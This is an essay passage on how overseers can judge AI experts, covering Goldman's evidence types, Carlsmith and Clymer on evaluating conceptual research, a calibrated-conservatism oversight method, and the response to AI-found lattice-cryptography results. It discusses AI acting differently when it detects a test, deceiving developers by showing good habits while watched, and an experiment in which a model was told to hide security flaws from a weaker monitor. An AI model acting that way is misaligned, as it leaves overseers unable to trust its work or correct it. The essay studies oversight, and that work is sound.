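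Hardwig's argument doesn't help a novice decide which expert to believe. Alvin Goldman addressed that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree. Some of these are more reliable than others when the expert is an AI.

| Goldman's evidence | How well it works for an AI |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's objections | Poorly. A model can reply fluently to anything, and training on human ratings can make wrong answers more persuasive. |
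| Agreement from other experts | Poorly among copies of one model, better among models with different training that use different methods. |
| Other experts' opinions of the expert, including qualifications | Well, as long as people in the field can still judge the AI's work. |
| Signs of bias or self-interest | Partly. The developer's interests are often clear, but training may have given the AI aims that nobody intended. |
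| Track record | Best. Testers can ask an AI thousands of questions, but it may behave differently when it can tell that it's a test. |

Goldman warns against simply counting experts. If a guru's followers would agree with whatever the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Likewise, if a thousand copies of a model always repeat its first answer, their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is right.

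Goldman also explains how a novice can judge an expert's track record without understanding the subject. A novice who can't check an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain day can still look up on that day and see whether it happens. This lets the novice avoid some of the trouble that Wentworth's clients have in choosing an expert. It doesn't help with claims that a novice can't later check by observation, including many of the claims that matter in AI safety.

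Overseers can also test an AI in ways that Goldman's novice couldn't test a person. They can ask it the same question in a hundred separate sessions, hint at a different preferred answer in each, and see whether its conclusion changes to match the hint. If it does, they have found a bias without understanding the answer.

### Research that only argument can judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds, according to how people can evaluate it.

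Progress on some work can be measured. For example, developers can measure how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, so anyone can tell whether a change helped. Ordinary science also involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was a fair test and what its result means, but further experiments and mathematics can settle many disputes. Conceptual research is work for which neither experiments nor formal methods help much. It includes most of philosophy and long-range forecasting, and parts of the overall argument that a new kind of AI system will be safe.

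These categories depend on what tests are available, not on how much original thought the work required. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because astronomers could check it against the orbit of Mercury.

Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because people can only think about it and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Mistakes may also do more harm. If an AI gives bad advice about making a model more capable, a training run fails and the developers try again, but they may not get a second attempt if it gives a bad argument that a powerful system is safe. Conceptual research therefore has the highest L and the weakest evidence for p.

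A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both. The likely explanation is that one study had measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells, which happens before the cells reabsorb it. Carlsmith replied that thinking of this explanation takes insight, but that people could probably test it once an AI had suggested it.

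The reader then pointed out that a person can usually check a missing idea that an AI names, but not its assurance that nothing is missing. The same problem arises when AI looks for bugs. Carlsmith thinks this is much like the difficulty of getting an AI's best suggestions in any other field, unless the AI is deliberately holding something back. That may be true, but a developer who misses a flaw in a safety argument could lose far more than the time a biologist usually loses by missing a good idea.

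Carlsmith's plan is to begin with safety research that experiments can check. AI could do a huge amount of this research, including research on how to oversee AI. People could then use the better oversight on conceptual work.

### Judging the researcher instead of the research

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers could train AI to do research that they don't know how to do themselves. They would start with AI agents whose views are about as reasonable as those of good human experts. They would then use questions with known answers to train and test the agents' habits, such as weighing evidence fairly and changing their views for good reasons. If the habits carried over to questions without known answers, the agents could improve on the experts' views as a good human researcher would, but much faster.

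Universities do something similar when they award a doctorate. The examiners can look at how the student works, even though they can't mark the discoveries the student will make in 20 years.

The main objection is that the habits might not carry over. Carlsmith considers a similar test, in which an AI trains on easy physics problems and people check how it does on slightly harder ones to estimate how it would do on problems too hard for them to mark. A reader pointed out that this could fail even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone, because good research and research that looks good to people get nearly the same marks on problems people can judge. People therefore can't tell from the tests which kind the AI has learned to produce, and the difference matters only on problems they can't judge.

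Human experts disagree about which existing safety research is good, so it is also unclear whose judgment the agents should start with. Agents that begin with one group's views may keep its blind spots. And an AI that wanted to deceive its developers could show good habits whenever it thought they were watching.

Clymer's argument is a good reason to think that agents can be trained to do conceptual work, but a much weaker reason to be 99% sure of any particular answer. Nobody has 300 conceptual questions like the new one, with agreed answers, to test the agents on.

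### Adjusting caution after each decision

An overseer who makes many similar decisions can start with a guess about how cautious to be and correct it as they go. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) describes a way to do this for AI systems that take a long series of actions.

1. The AI proposes several actions and scores each one for usefulness. One of the options is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person.
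2. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every action too. An action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the baseline.
3. The system multiplies each penalty by a number, λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the action's usefulness. It takes the action with the highest total.
4. If the action did harm, the loss is 1, and if it didn't, the loss is 0. The system then changes λ to λ + η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments.

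For example, say a change to a program scores 0.9 for usefulness and has a penalty of 2, while the baseline scores 0.3 and has no penalty. When λ is 0.2, the change has a net score of 0.5, which is higher than the baseline's 0.3. When λ is 0.4, its net score falls to 0.1, which is lower than the baseline's. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action on λ.

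Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T.

Here λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is a value high enough that the system always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 3, the average is at most 16% after 100 decisions and 6.1% after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an enemy picks the situations the system faces.

The proof assumes that the baseline never does harm, and that the overseers' scores always differ at least slightly between the baseline and any other action. It also assumes that somebody finds out after each action whether it did harm. A weaker form of the guarantee still holds if these reports arrive late or contain random errors. The guarantee would fail if nobody ever noticed some kind of harm, because λ would keep falling while the harm continued.

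Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. A Claude model wrote three solutions to each, and half the time the most thorough one contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the model to hide. A weaker model reviewed each solution ten times, seeing the solution and four random files from the project each time, and the penalties were based on these reviews.

| How the system chose | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
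|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline (the least thorough solution) | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at 5% it solved only slightly more problems than the baseline. The researchers knew which solutions had flaws because they had arranged the flaws, so the reports used for λ were always correct. An overseer who can't follow the AI's work would often have no such report.

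The target is also easy to misread because it covers all decisions, including those where the system chose the safe baseline. If the system chooses the baseline four times out of five and meets a 5% target, a quarter of its other actions could still be harmful. The method learns from failures, so it needs failures that the overseer can tolerate. Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

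### A decision about encryption

In late 2026 many organisations had to decide what to do about an AI's answer that few of their staff could follow. Because quantum computers may one day break much of the encryption that protects today's data, the US standards agency, NIST, had chosen replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices in these two standards have extra structure that makes the encryption faster but might also help an attacker.

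An unreleased version of Claude found a way to exploit that structure. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*) and published four papers on 30 November. The papers contain 541 pages, and Lean has checked all 132 of their main theorems (每日天使, 2026, *人类最强加密防线被破解？*), using proofs that AI also wrote.

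The most important result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. It shows that these problems become harder much more slowly than cryptographers had believed as the structured parts of the lattice get bigger. The result describes this growth but doesn't establish how much computation it would take to break a real key. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each structured part at a fixed size of 256 and increase security by adding more parts.

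The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, estimated how much computation the attack would need. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts it far above 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even for the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far beyond what anyone can carry out. The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate the computation, so even this reassurance depends partly on AI. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of many trillions without changing the conclusion.

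CIRG does expect improvements to the attack soon, and doesn't know whether they will threaten real systems. No Lean proof can answer that.

Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that a correct formal proof may not match every claim in the published papers, and 每日天使 lists that match among the things still to follow up. Lean also didn't check Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers. That statement is more reassuring if the company looked hard, which is why CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, what resisted, and how much effort they put in.

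The experts were addressing different questions, so someone who read only their headlines could have thought they disagreed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had seen the title of the main paper hours before the release, concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he added that the algorithm was apparently impractical. He was writing about whether the underlying problems are hard in principle, while CIRG was writing about how much computation it would take to break a key. Both can be right, but an administrator needs CIRG's answer.

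The practical advice depended on whether an organisation had already moved to post-quantum cryptography. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose their data by making a mistake in a rushed change. Two days later NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations that hadn't yet moved should "aggressively accelerate" their move, starting with high-risk systems.

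CIRG also recommended continuing the move, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations than the new attack needs. Under the threshold rule, this risk is a harm of waiting, because an organisation that kept its old encryption until experts fully understood the papers would remain exposed to it.

To limit the damage from a mistake, the panel also recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two methods each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. That chance could be close to 5% if both methods rely on structured lattices, because one discovery could break them together.

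CIRG also wants engineers to be able to replace one encryption method quickly, which would serve the same purpose as the water company's holding tank. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes this as being able to change algorithms while keeping a system secure and running.

On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move immediately. The discoveries were unpublished, so most of those operators couldn't examine the evidence even if they had the expertise. They had to judge the agencies instead, much as Hardwig's layperson judges an engineer. An operator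 who could already swap methods easily would lose little by following the advice, even if the threat turned out to be small.
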